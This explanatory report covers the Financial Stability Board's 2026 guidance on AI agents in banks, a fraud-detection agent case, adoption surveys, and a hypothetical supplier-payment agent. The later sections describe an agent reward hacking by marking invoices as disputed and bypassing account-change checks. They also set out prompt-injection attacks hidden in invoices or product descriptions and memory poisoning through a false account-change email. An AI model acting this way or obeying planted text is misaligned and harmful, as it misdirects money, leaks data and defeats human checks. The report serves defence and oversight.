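# The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance on AI agents in banks

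## The Financial Stability Board and its June 2026 draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates financial regulators. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft report on how banks, insurers and other financial firms can adopt artificial intelligence responsibly, and the final version followed on 15 October. Part of the report concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human oversight. An agent that can move money or open customer files can do damage that a forecasting program cannot. The FSB therefore proposed guardrails for agents, which are limits on what an AI system may do and checks it must pass before it acts.

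The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009. The banking crisis of the previous two years had spread across borders faster than national authorities could coordinate, and the leaders wanted a permanent body to watch for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole. According to an FSB press release (2026), its members are the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, international groups of sector regulators, and committees of central bank experts. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it.

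The Board has no power over any bank. Its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states in an opening notice that the Board's activities and decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or duties. The Board's recommendations gain legal force only where a country's legislature or its supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, write them into their own rules.

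The Board describes the recommendations in its June 2026 draft, which it calls sound practices, as a "menu". It does not intend them as an international standard or a prescribed approach, or want them to influence a firm's choice of technology. Firms that follow them must still comply with local law. In its strongest phrase, the Board "strongly encourages" boards of directors and senior managers to consult the practices when they consider strategy, technology and risk. Each practice describes in the present tense what firms do, and none contains the word "must" or "should".

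Two officials spoke for the draft when it appeared. Michelle Bowman, vice chair for supervision at the US Federal Reserve, chairs the Board's Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, leads that committee's work on AI. Bowman said that members had worked to an accelerated timetable and that the final report would be "a US G20 deliverable", meaning work that the United States wanted finished during its 2026 presidency of the G20.

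The Board had published on AI three times before. A November 2017 report covered AI and machine learning in financial services. In November 2024 the Board singled out four weaknesses through which AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks, and poor models, data or governance. An October 2025 report covered monitoring AI adoption and the weaknesses that come with it. The June draft builds on this work and adds more risks, including a list specific to agents.

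The public had six weeks to comment, until 22 July. In August the FSB (2026) posted responses from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, among many others. Bailey (2026) wrote *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* on 12 October, ahead of their meeting in Bangkok, and the Board published its guidance on 15 October. The guidance still has 12 sound practices, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The main change, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), was a call for stronger human oversight of agents.

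### What an AI agent is

The June draft's glossary defines "agentic AI" as systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often deciding and acting with limited human oversight. The Board distinguishes these systems from two older kinds: "traditional AI", which mostly makes predictions, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

A predictive model takes in figures about a business and returns a number, such as the probability that the business will default. A loan officer then decides what to do with the number, or the bank applies a fixed rule. Banks have used such models for years, both to assess new applications and to monitor existing loans. The Board describes a large regional bank that monitors its small-business loans this way. In 2022 its models identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble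 repaying.

A chatbot, or another tool built on a large language model (software trained on text to produce text), can summarize an applicant's accounts when a loan officer asks. A medium-sized commercial bank described in the draft built an assistant that extracts figures from an applicant's documents and drafts parts of the credit proposal. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The assistant extracted financial data with a little over 80% accuracy, so somebody still has to check its work. It only produces a document, and nothing happens to the applicant until a member of staff acts on it.

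An agent would receive a goal, such as getting the application ready for a decision, and work out the steps itself. It might fetch the account history from the bank's database, notice that last year's tax return is missing, email the applicant to ask for it, run the predictive model, have a language model draft the proposal, and enter the result in the loan system. If the bank had given it the permissions, it could also approve the loan and pay out the money. An agent may thus include both of the older tools, but it also chooses the next step and can carry it out.

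This changes which mistakes a bank has to look for and how it can find them. The bank can compare a default forecast with what borrowers later did. A written summary has no single correct version, so people have to judge it, but a reader can catch an error before it matters. The Board notes that a firm using an agent has to check whether the steps along the way were appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. In the loan example, the agent could email one customer's accounts to another and still deliver a flawless proposal. The Board describes how to assess agents as an active area of research.

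The language model inside an agent is one source of such errors, because its output varies by chance. In an annex to the draft, the Board imagines a firm that gives an agent a short, well-defined set of operational tasks. The agent could still repeat a task, do the tasks in the wrong order or try to work outside its assigned range. The firm therefore keeps the agent away from all financial transactions until it has done more testing.

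### The 12 sound practices

Practices 1 to 4 cover governance of the whole firm, and practices 5 to 10 cover the life cycle of an individual AI system. Practice 11, on cyber risk, and practice 12, on outside suppliers, apply at every stage of that life cycle.

| No. | Subject | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic direction | The board of directors and senior managers fit AI to the firm's business model, its strategy and the amount of risk it will accept |
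| 2 | Governance and accountability | Defines who answers for what |
| 3 | Risk management framework | Brings AI risks into its existing framework and documents its uses of AI |
| 4 | Adaptability | Adjusts its oversight, controls and skills as AI changes |
| 5 | Materiality and risk assessment | Assesses each use of AI at the start and again later |
| 6 | Selection | Chooses a model or system that suits the business need and the risk |
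| 7 | Data governance | Keeps the data for training, testing and use accurate, complete and secure |
| 8 | Explainability and transparency | Learns how far people can explain a system's outputs, and adds other controls where they cannot |
| 9 | Performance management | Tests systems and monitors them in use |
| 10 | Human oversight | Matches human oversight to the system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability |
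| 11 | Cyber and technology risk | Manages AI-related cyber risks and includes AI scenarios in its tests and exercises |
| 12 | Outside suppliers | Manages suppliers' performance, openness and data quality, and its own dependence on them |

The Board's illustrative scheme divides a system's life into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. The Board says that no standard sequence exists and that firms can use their own.

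The draft covers all types of AI, and only a small part of it deals with agents. None of the 12 practices mentions them by name. Most of the provisions on agents are under practice 10, in a list of a dozen steps for generative and agentic AI that takes up less than two of the main text's 51 pages. The list includes boundaries on what an agent may do and controls on its access to payments. One item under practice 11 is least privilege, the rule that a firm gives an agent only the permissions its task needs. Scattered remarks elsewhere deal with recording, explaining and testing agents. The Board seems to have been unsure about these proportions, since it asked in one of its seven consultation questions whether the draft struck the right balance between the risks of all AI and those of newer forms such as agents.

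Much of the press coverage led with agents. Reuters ran *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* in June, and PYMNTS published *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) the same day. Other coverage kept to AI in general, such as Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The Board's press release does not mention agents, and neither does the law firm Orrick's summary of the 12 practices, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The emphasis on agents is defensible as news, because the advice on them is newer, while much of the advice on governance, data and suppliers adapts what supervisors already ask for. But anyone who read only the headlines about agents would have thought the report was a set of rules for them, when it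 is general guidance on AI.

According to the press release, the Board did not develop the practices to address the recent risks from frontier models, the most capable AI systems, though it expects some of the practices to help firms respond to those risks.

### Proportionality, materiality and risk

The Board asks firms to apply the 12 practices proportionately. More robust measures may suit a firm that is large, complex and closely connected to others, or that uses AI in critical functions. A small firm may apply only the practices relevant to it, or modify them. For record-keeping, some large international banks run a central inventory on dedicated software, which logs each system's purpose, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff, while some banks that have adopted little AI use a spreadsheet.

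In a speech on 7 July, during the consultation, Bowman argued for a similar principle in regulation itself, with lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The effect of this approach would depend largely on how a firm decides that a use is low-risk.

Practice 5 calls for firms to assess the materiality and risk of each use of AI. Materiality is the importance of the use to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties, including duties to customers. Risk is the harm it could do to the firm or its customers. The two often go together, and a firm may assess them in a single process, but the June draft emphasizes the distinction with the example of an agent. An agent with a task of low materiality may still have access to the firm's systems or to a large amount of sensitive data, and it can do significant harm if it acts outside its limits, by accident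 or otherwise.

An agent that files incoming documents does clerical work, and the bank could manage without it for a week. But the agent may need to open any customer's record to file each document correctly. A bank that ranked its AI by importance alone would put this agent near the bottom and check it least.

The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. Its executive summary allows lighter treatment for uses that are "less material, lower risk or less complex". Read literally, the "or" would allow lighter treatment of the filing agent just because its task is modest. But in the later chapter on practice 5, how strict the guardrails and human oversight need to be depends on both materiality and risk. A firm that wrote its policy from the summary could miss this.

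A firm judges the risk of a use by the system's autonomy, its access to systems and sensitive data, the range of actions it can take, and whether people can feasibly oversee it. The firm estimates both the inherent risk, before any controls, and the residual risk, with controls in place. The filing agent's inherent risk is high because of its access. If the bank lets it see only the name and account number on each record, the residual risk falls even though the task stays the same.

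Both ratings can change. Firms often try AI in a minor function and extend it to critical operations as they gain confidence, so materiality can rise even if the software stays the same. The Board therefore asks firms to reassess both ratings regularly. It also asks them to reassess materiality whenever they decide to scale up a use, and risk after events such as an incident or a drop in performance. The Board adds in a footnote that some agents and models have proved capable of actions that their designers neither planned nor expected. A firm's first estimate of what an agent can do may therefore be too low.

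## A bank's fraud-detection agent and the spread of agents in finance

The FSB's June draft describes one AI agent at work in detail. A large international bank built it to spot new kinds of fraud and propose rules against them. The draft does not name the bank, but the details match those in *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences* (2026), which Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, published on 24 April, about seven weeks before the draft. Both accounts give the same number of monitored signals, building time, share of rules and fall in losses over the same half-year, so the reported results come from the bank itself.

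### From a suspicious pattern to a new rule

Commonwealth Bank had a large fraud-detection system before it built the agent. Its AI models monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card and online payments, password resets and changes of address. The bank processes about 20 million payments a day and sends customers about 40,000 warnings through its app.

This system includes rules that mark certain payments as suspicious. One hypothetical rule would hold an online card payment if the customer changed their address within the past hour and has never used the shop before. Criminals change their methods once a rule starts to catch them, so the bank has to keep revising its rules.

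The agent does part of that revision. It searches transaction and payments data around the clock. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses how serious the pattern is, analyzes the context and drafts a rule to catch similar payments. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it takes effect, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop.

The agent cannot put a rule into force, so protection against its mistakes depends on how well analysts review its rules. A bad rule that an analyst approved could block genuine payments across the bank.

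The bank's own data scientists and engineers built the agent in three months, on a cloud platform that gives it real-time data. They already had a screening system and years of fraud data to build on, which probably explains some of the speed. A bank whose records are scattered across old systems would probably take longer.

### The fall in fraud losses

By April the agent had helped write or update three quarters of Commonwealth Bank's card fraud rules. In *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (September 2026), the bank reported that staff working with the agent had updated most of its roughly 3,000 fraud rules "in recent months". Putting a change into effect now took minutes instead of days.

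These numbers are good evidence that the fraud team uses the agent's output, but not that the rules got better, since an "update" could be anything from a new rule to a small change in a threshold. The share of proposals that the analysts rejected would be more informative about both the agent and how closely people check it, but neither the bank nor the Board gives it.

The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year (July to December 2025) compared with the same months of 2024. In its June draft, the Board attributes the fall partly to the agent, which it says "helped reduce fraud losses". The bank was more cautious in its April announcement, crediting its "fraud detection technology" as a whole with having "played a role".

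Commonwealth Bank had also published the figure before it announced the agent, in *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), released on 5 February 2026. There the bank credits its machine-learning screening of payments and its warnings to customers, and does not mention the fraud agent. The Board thus attributed a result of the whole system to the agent. Trade coverage, such as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, then repeated the Board's version.

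The April announcement gives no starting date, so the agent may not have been running during those six months. It had worked on three quarters of the card rules by April, which means it might have started well before December. But if the bank could revise most of 3,000 rules within a few months, the agent could have done that work early in 2026, too late to affect the 2025 losses.

Several other changes could have lowered losses in the same period:

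- During 2025 the bank used a new model to score the risk of card payments made online or by phone. The bank estimates that the model made its alerts over 14% more accurate and cut potential losses by about 29 million Australian dollars.
- In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank (2025) announced a security feature in its app that reduces the need for one-time passcodes to authorize online card payments.
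- The bank was using bots from Apate.ai, a cyber-intelligence company, to keep scammers talking and gather information about their methods. It fed that information into its fraud detection.

By the first half of 2025, customers' losses to scams had already fallen 76% from their peak in the second half of 2022. Scams, in which a criminal tricks the customer into paying, usually count separately from fraud, in which the customer never authorized the payment, so the two kinds of loss may not follow the same trend. Still, the earlier fall in scam losses is a reason to doubt that fraud losses would have stayed level without the agent.

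The bank would need a comparison group to measure the agent's share. It could apply the agent's rules to a random half of its cards for a month and keep the old rules on the other half. To avoid leaving some customers less protected, it could instead run the proposed rules silently beside the existing ones and count the frauds each set would have caught. The bank mentions "ongoing testing" with "strong fraud detection outcomes" but publishes no numbers from it.

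Such a test should also count the genuine payments that each set of rules would stop. Any bank can reduce fraud by blocking more payments, but this also prevents more honest customers from paying. The Board's case study doesn't report how many genuine payments were stopped.

Even a real fall in fraud at one bank could overstate the benefit to the public, because criminals could presumably move to another bank's customers. James Roberts, who heads the bank's work on fraud and scams, describes criminals making a similar move, from text messages to other messaging services, when controls improve. The agent also does not cover every kind of fraud. According to MPA's *CommBank rolls out AI agent as it probes $1bn mortgage fraud*, the bank was investigating a suspected billion-dollar mortgage fraud when it announced the agent, which searches payments data.

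The case is fairly good evidence that a large bank can build an agent quickly and fit it into its fraud team's work, but it is weak evidence that agents reduce fraud.

### How many firms use agents

The Board cited firms' growing interest in agents as one reason for strengthening its advice in October, according to 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Evidence of interest is easier to find than evidence of use. The figure circulating in the press is 52%, which Retail Banker International gave as the share of financial firms "already experimenting" with agentic AI. That figure comes from a University of Cambridge survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), not from the June draft.

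The Centre collected answers online between October 2025 and January 2026. The 52% refers to 352 firms, 203 of them fintechs (financial companies built around digital technology) and 149 traditional institutions. The Centre defined agentic AI as autonomous, multi-step systems that can carry out complex workflows "without continuous human intervention". It sorted firms by stage (little or no use, exploring, piloting, scaling or transforming) and counted those at the piloting stage or beyond as active adopters.

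The total therefore includes pilots, which make up more than half of it, with 29% of firms piloting agents and 23% having gone further. The Centre's report calls this result "active adoption", while Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) calls it "experimenting". Bryan Zhang, the Centre's executive director, told Computer Weekly that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream". That is a generous reading, since about three quarters of the firms surveyed had not got past a pilot.

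The Centre also compared groups of firms, using answers from 339 of the 352:

| Group | Not yet piloting | Piloting | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs (199) | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Traditional institutions (140) | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Fewer than 50 employees (126) | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| 50 or more employees (213) | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Advanced economies (145) | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Emerging and developing economies (194) | 45% | 29% | 26% |

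Fintechs are ahead of traditional institutions mainly in pilots. Their deployment rates are almost the same, though the figure for traditional institutions represents only 32 firms. Among firms that were advanced in AI generally, 34% had deployed agents, compared with 17% of the rest. The Centre suggests that agents may depend on data systems and governance that a firm already has, which would fit Commonwealth Bank's experience.

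The sample is a poor guide to the largest banks, whose failures would matter most for financial stability. Only 19 of the 352 firms had more than 50,000 employees, and 129 had 50 or fewer. Firms volunteered after hearing about the survey through partner organizations, direct contact or LinkedIn, and they assessed their own progress. The Centre warns that firms engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Over half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. With budgets that small, many of their agents are probably packaged products that do modest tasks, unlike a system that monitors a national bank's payments.

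A survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites for comparison, found that 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agents and 21% had put them into production. The 42% is lower than Cambridge's 52% even though it includes firms that were only assessing agents, so the two surveys' respondents must have been different firms or understood the terms differently. The surveys' deployment figures are close, and a fifth to a quarter of responding firms is a more useful estimate than 52% of how many had agents doing regular work at the start of 2026.

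The term "agentic AI" is also used loosely. Under that heading, next to the fraud agent, the FSB describes a digital bank's facial recognition tool. The tool compares a customer's face with a database and checks the background of the photograph for signs of a mule account, which criminals use to move stolen money. Nothing in the description suggests that the tool plans its own steps, as the FSB's glossary requires of an agent. If the FSB classes such a tool as agentic, some survey respondents have surely done the same.

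All these figures are also becoming outdated. Since the Cambridge survey closed in January, Commonwealth Bank alone has described three uses of agents, none of which is to move customers' money. Besides the fraud agent, it has tools that look for cyber threats. *Commonwealth Bank in Australia Deploys Custom AI Threat Hunter* (Apostol, 2026) reports that these tools cut the time to analyze a new risk from two days to 30 minutes. The bank also runs what it calls a "swarm" of agents that draw scammers into conversation. By September, they had held more than 350,000 exchanges by message or voice.

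### Insurers and traders

The Cambridge comparison does not separate banks from insurers or trading firms, and the June draft mostly describes each industry's use of AI in general. Banks use AI widely in operations and risk management but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions, partly because its outputs are hard to explain. Insurers are adding AI to older rule-based systems for handling claims and assessing applicants. Payment companies use it especially to check the identity of new customers.

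The draft's main insurance example is close to an agent, though the Board does not call it one. A large international insurer receives about 4,000 emails a month asking for a preliminary view of a client. Staff used to need a day for a simple request and two or three days for a complex one. Now a system reads the email, analyzes the client's details and drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the assessment. Whether the system counts as an agent depends on how much of this sequence it chooses itself, which the Board does not describe.

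Agents have a clearer role in trading, mostly in research. Some large banks and brokers have given traders an agent that can use live data from different markets to compare several hedging strategies, which are ways to offset a possible loss. The trader still makes the decision. Early results suggest that the agent saves a lot of time, though the Board gives no figure.

The Board found "little evidence at present" that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading, citing a 2026 publication by FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets. This finding does not cover older trading programs, which already place orders far faster than any person could approve them, and the Board lists high-frequency trading among current uses of AI. The Board did not find a language model, or an agent built on one, that runs the whole process from reading the news to placing the trade.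 Trading firms have good reason to keep their methods secret, so outsiders might not see early cases.

Firms are already exploring the use of agents for most of the trading process. The Board describes agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare the instructions for a trade. If a firm also let such an agent send the instructions, the agent could trade on its own without any change to its model.

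## An agent with access to payments: the risks and the proposed limits

Permission to act matters as much in payments as in trading. Suppose a bank builds an agent to pay its suppliers, such as the companies that clean its branches and repair its cash machines. The example and its figures are invented, but the risks and most of the limits come from the FSB's June draft.

The agent receives about 30 invoices by email each working day and handles each one in around ten steps. It reads the amount and the due date, finds the matching purchase order, checks that someone recorded the delivery, looks up the supplier's account number in a register, submits the payment and updates the accounts. It can email a supplier about a missing detail, and it keeps notes on each supplier for future invoices. Its goal is to pay every valid invoice by the due date.

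The bank could cope with a week of late payments to suppliers, so the agent's materiality is modest. The risk is high because the agent can send money out of the bank, and the recipient may move it on before anyone notices.

### How the agent could go wrong

The Board's list of agent risks begins with unauthorized actions. An agent pursues a goal the firm has set, but it can also change its objectives as it learns about its surroundings. Suppose an invoice due today shows a new account number, and the bank requires staff to phone the supplier before changing the number in its register. An agent with permission to edit the register could enter the new number itself and pay on time. Even if the money reached the right company, the agent would have bypassed the bank's main protection against forged account changes. The Board warns that such actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

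Erroneous actions are more ordinary. For example, an agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier attached it again to a reminder. Or a manager might tell the agent to "clear the backlog", forgetting that the backlog includes invoices the bank is holding back because the work was poor. The Board mentions unclear instructions, missing information and goals that don't match what the firm wants as causes of such errors. Some errors appear only after the agent starts live work.

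In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, so its failure can look like success. If the bank judges its agent by the number of overdue invoices at the end of the day, the agent could mark every difficult invoice as "disputed", which takes it off the overdue list. The agent would get a perfect score, but the suppliers would still be waiting for their money. According to the Board, reward hacking is common in systems that learn from human feedback, and it can also arise in agents.

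The agent could leak data even without an attacker. For example, if a cleaning company asks why its bill hasn't been paid, the agent might reply by forwarding an internal discussion that contains a rival's price. The Board attributes such accidental leaks to agents failing to recognize which data are sensitive.

An agent could disrupt connected systems when a payment system responds slowly. The agent submits a payment to a supplier, receives no confirmation and submits it again, hundreds of times a minute. If the bank's customers use the same payment system, their payments slow down too. Some of the repeated requests may also go through, so the supplier gets paid several times.

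Agents can also cause problems together even when each works as intended. Suppose a second agent manages the bank's cash and moves any surplus out of the operating account at noon. The payments agent finds too little money in the afternoon, so it starts paying in the morning. The cash agent detects the earlier outflow and moves the surplus earlier still, so the payments agent starts paying some bills the day before. After a few weeks, the bank is paying its suppliers long before it has to. The Board warns about such unforeseen interactions and about agents that collude, for example in cyber attacks. For a bank with a few agents in its back office, unplanned interaction seems more likely than collusion.

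### How small errors add up

The Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal and make an error in any of them. The hypothetical agent takes about 300 steps a day (30 invoices at ten steps each). If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of a day without errors is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 74%, so the agent has about a 26% chance of making at least one error each day.

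| Error rate per step | Chance of an error in one invoice | Chance of an error in one day | Invoices with an error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 95% | about 720 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% | about 75 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | about 7 |

The last column assumes 250 working days, or 7,500 invoices.

Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the layout of one supplier's invoice will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. For the same average error rate, clustering means fewer bad days but more errors on each. Many errors would be harmless, such as a misspelled note in the accounts. If an automatic check caught nine in ten errors before they had any effect, the harmful rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

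The rate of 0.1% is illustrative. The June draft gives no error rates for agents, though it warns of a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task but not consistently enough for a firm to rely on it. A bank that watched its agent pay ten invoices correctly would know that the agent can do the task, but very little about how consistently it would do so.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

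The agent has to read text from outside the bank, and some of that text may come from criminals. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. An invoice could include an instruction to send the money to a different account, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The language model inside the agent receives both the bank's instructions and the invoice as text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction instead of the bank's.

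In one attack from *AutoDojo* (2026), a set of tests for defenses against prompt injection, the user asks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to pay a bill. The bill contains instructions, disguised as an important message from the user, to send money to the attacker's account first and to name one of the user's favorite foods in that payment. The agent can find a favorite food in the transaction history. A payment can therefore send personal data out of a bank along with the money.

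In this test, a filter called PIGuard scored each sentence of the bill and removed the planted message before the agent could act on it, which reduced the success rate of this fixed attack to zero. However, *AutoDojo* also generates adaptive attacks, which pursue the same goal in different words. A bank that tested its filter only against well-known wordings would learn little about how the filter would perform against a criminal who kept rewriting the message.

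Another experiment suggests that payment tasks may be harder to attack than others. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports attacks on GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, as it worked on 48 tasks. Of these, 16 were banking tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for agents, and the researchers added the other 32. Tasks that required the agent to carry out an action, including transfers and payments, appeared less susceptible than others.

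The result is only mildly reassuring about the supplier agent. The study was about leaks of personal data, whereas a criminal who sends a false invoice usually wants money. The study also supported earlier evidence that attacks work better when they closely match the user's real task, and an instruction to pay a different account is very close to paying a bill.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on AI in financial technology, distinguishes attacks that alter characters or words, which exploit weaknesses in how software reads text, from attacks that use whole sentences or chains of instructions, which can redirect an agent's plan. It reports an average success rate of about 72% for one attack on commercial agents. A bank can't use that figure as an estimate for its own agent, because success depends heavily on the task and the defenses. The two experiments on banking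 tasks used models that are now far behind the best ones, so they are better evidence that this kind of attack is possible than of how often it would work today.

The planted text can take effect long after the agent reads it. In March, a criminal posing as the cleaning company emails the agent to say that its account number will change on 1 June. The email doesn't ask for a payment, so it doesn't look urgent, and the agent adds the number to its notes. When the real company sends an invoice in June, the agent sends the payment to the criminal's account. A filter checking that invoice would find nothing wrong with it. The Board calls this memory poisoning, in which an attacker puts false data into an agent's knowledge base to influence its behavior over time.

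### Identity and permissions

The June draft lists its limits on agents in no particular order, but a bank would probably start by giving the agent its own identifier. If the agent instead used the login of a clerk in the accounts department, the records would show the clerk editing the register, and the bank could not block the agent without also blocking the clerk. An identifier makes unauthorized actions easier to trace and stop, but it does not prevent them, because an agent can still follow a planted instruction under its own identifier.

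Some banks attach more information to the identifier. The Board reports that their inventories of AI systems list the tools each agent can use and the guardrails around it. A bank that reuses one agent for several purposes may also record the agent's known risks and permitted uses. More mature firms give the agent a "certification", which means they have reviewed it and approved it for use within set boundaries. If another department wanted to use the supplier agent to pay customers' refunds, the certification would show that the firm had not approved it for that purpose.

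The next limit is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. The supplier agent needs to read the register but not to edit it or open customers' records. Without permission to edit, it could not have entered the new account number in the earlier example. The Board applies the same rule to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent uses for parts of its task. Otherwise the supplier agent could get around its limits by handing the edit to a sub-agent with wider access.

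Least privilege reduces unauthorized actions and data leaks, but the agent's job still requires permission to read purchase orders, which contain prices, and to start payments. A planted instruction that misuses only these permissions would pass every access check. The false account number in the agent's notes also remains a danger unless the bank makes the agent take account numbers only from the register.

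The Board also recommends "dynamic" access management, which grants, changes or withdraws an agent's permissions in real time, because systems designed for human users have limitations when the user is an agent. The bank could let the agent start a payment only after an invoice has matched a purchase order, and only for that supplier and amount. The permission would expire after one use. This would stop the flood of repeated requests and most double payments, and make a planted instruction much harder to carry out.

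Such a system can fail when its information about the situation is wrong. If a dishonest employee has created a false purchase order, the invoice will match it and the system will allow the payment. Dynamic systems may also use AI themselves, as the Board notes in its definition, so they can make their own errors. For payments, a bank could avoid those errors by using simple fixed rules, since matching a number on an invoice to a number on an order does not require AI.

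### Forbidden actions and outside contact

The bank can also forbid particular actions or require a person's approval for them. The Board's examples of what might need approval are high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. The bank could forbid the supplier agent to pay an account that is not in the register, pay the same invoice number twice or send attachments outside the bank.

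These rules are more reliable in the payment software than in the agent's instructions. The language model processes an instruction such as "never pay an unregistered account" as text, like everything else it reads, so a planted message could cause it to ignore the instruction. A rule in the payment software would block the payment whatever the model produced. The bank can also label the data. The June draft describes files that carry information about their sensitivity and permitted uses, which could mark the rival's price as internal. Such a label would work reliably only if the email system checked it before sending anything.

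A list of forbidden actions covers only what someone thought of in advance. The bank in this example would probably not have thought to forbid marking invoices as disputed, since an honest clerk does so every week. A list of permitted actions is safer because it forbids anything unforeseen by default, but it would still allow the agent to mark invoices as disputed. Access rules are poor protection against reward hacking, which often uses permitted actions for the wrong purpose. A better score would help more, such as one that counted disputed invoices as unpaid until a person had confirmed the dispute.

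The Board also suggests limiting what an agent can interact with, including data, other systems and other agents, until the firm is confident that the agent can do so safely. The supplier agent could start with invoices from 20 long-standing suppliers, no outgoing email and no connection to the cash agent. With these limits, it could not leak the rival's price to the cleaning company, and the spiral of ever earlier payments could not begin.

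But the agent must read invoices to do its job, so some outside text will always reach it. Even emails from a long-standing supplier may be unsafe, because a criminal may have taken over the account. Testing an agent in isolation also reveals little about what will happen when the bank connects the two agents. The Board therefore suggests testing how agents interact before and after deployment.

### Limits on the money itself

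Even with these controls, some bad payments will get through, so the bank needs to limit the loss from each one. The June draft suggests human approval or dual authorization for transactions above a certain value. This reduces the damage from any single large payment, whether an error or an attack caused it. Its effectiveness depends on what the approvers check. If two people check a payment against the same invoice, and the invoice has a false account number, both will approve it.

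Small payments that don't need approval can still add up. Suppose the bank requires approval for any payment over $10,000. A criminal who knows or guesses this sends 40 false invoices in one day, each for $9,500, and gets them past the earlier checks. The agent pays out $380,000 without needing anyone's approval.

The bank therefore needs a cumulative limit, which the June draft does not mention. The bank's genuine small invoices normally total about $60,000 a day, so it could require approval for any payment that would bring the day's unapproved total above $80,000. The agent would then pay eight of the false invoices, or $76,000, and hold the ninth. The bank could also limit payments to any one account to $15,000 a week. If all the false invoices named the same account, only one would be paid.

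| Limits on payments without approval | Loss in one day | Loss if the attack continues for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment | $380,000 | $7.6 million |
| The same, plus $80,000 a day in total | $76,000 | $1.52 million |
| The same, plus $15,000 a week to any one account | $9,500 | $38,000 |

The figures are for a criminal who attacks every working day without anyone at the bank noticing, which becomes less plausible as the weeks pass. Under the daily limit, the false invoices would also use up the allowance for genuine ones, and unpaid suppliers would soon complain.

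These limits have gaps. If the daily total resets at midnight, the criminal can take $76,000 just before and another $76,000 just after, so a moving 24-hour window is better. If the bank runs four copies of the agent and gives each its own limit, the possible loss is four times as large. A criminal with 40 accounts in the supplier register could bring the four-week loss back up to $1.52 million by spreading the payments among them. The phone call that staff make before they add or change an account is therefore at least as important as the weekly limit.

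A payment's value is also a poor measure of risk on its own. A payment of $9,000 to an account the bank added yesterday deserves more attention than one of $12,000 to a company it has paid every month for ten years. The October guidance asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters.

A stricter option in the June draft is to give the agent no access to the payment system. The agent would prepare each payment and a member of staff would send it. The repeated requests could no longer slow down customers' payments, and no planted instruction could move money by itself. The bank would lose some of the speed it built the agent for, but it would still save the work of matching invoices to orders.

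The employee might receive a file of 30 payments each afternoon and release them all with one click. The payment system would treat the file as authorized even if the agent had put a criminal's account number in it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, demonstrated a similar weakness. The protocol uses digitally signed mandates to record what a user has authorized an agent to buy. In the test, instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how an agent ranked the products. This kind of attack happens before anyone signs, so the signature can be valid even though the purchase isn't what the user wanted.

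A second attack in *Whispers of Wealth* exposed other users' data while an agent was retrieving payment credentials. A signature would not prevent that, but least privilege might, if the agent could retrieve only the current user's credentials. For the supplier payments, the bank could use separate software to check every account number in the file against the register just before release. The agent would have no access to that software, so a planted instruction could not change the result.

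### Records and hostile tests

The Board suggests that firms keep an audit trail of an agent's important intermediate steps, including its reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome. The record of the outcome would include the agent's own interpretation of success. In the reward hacking example, anyone who read an entry such as "no overdue invoices: 14 marked as disputed" would see the problem. Access records can also show that an agent has started to open files it does not need.

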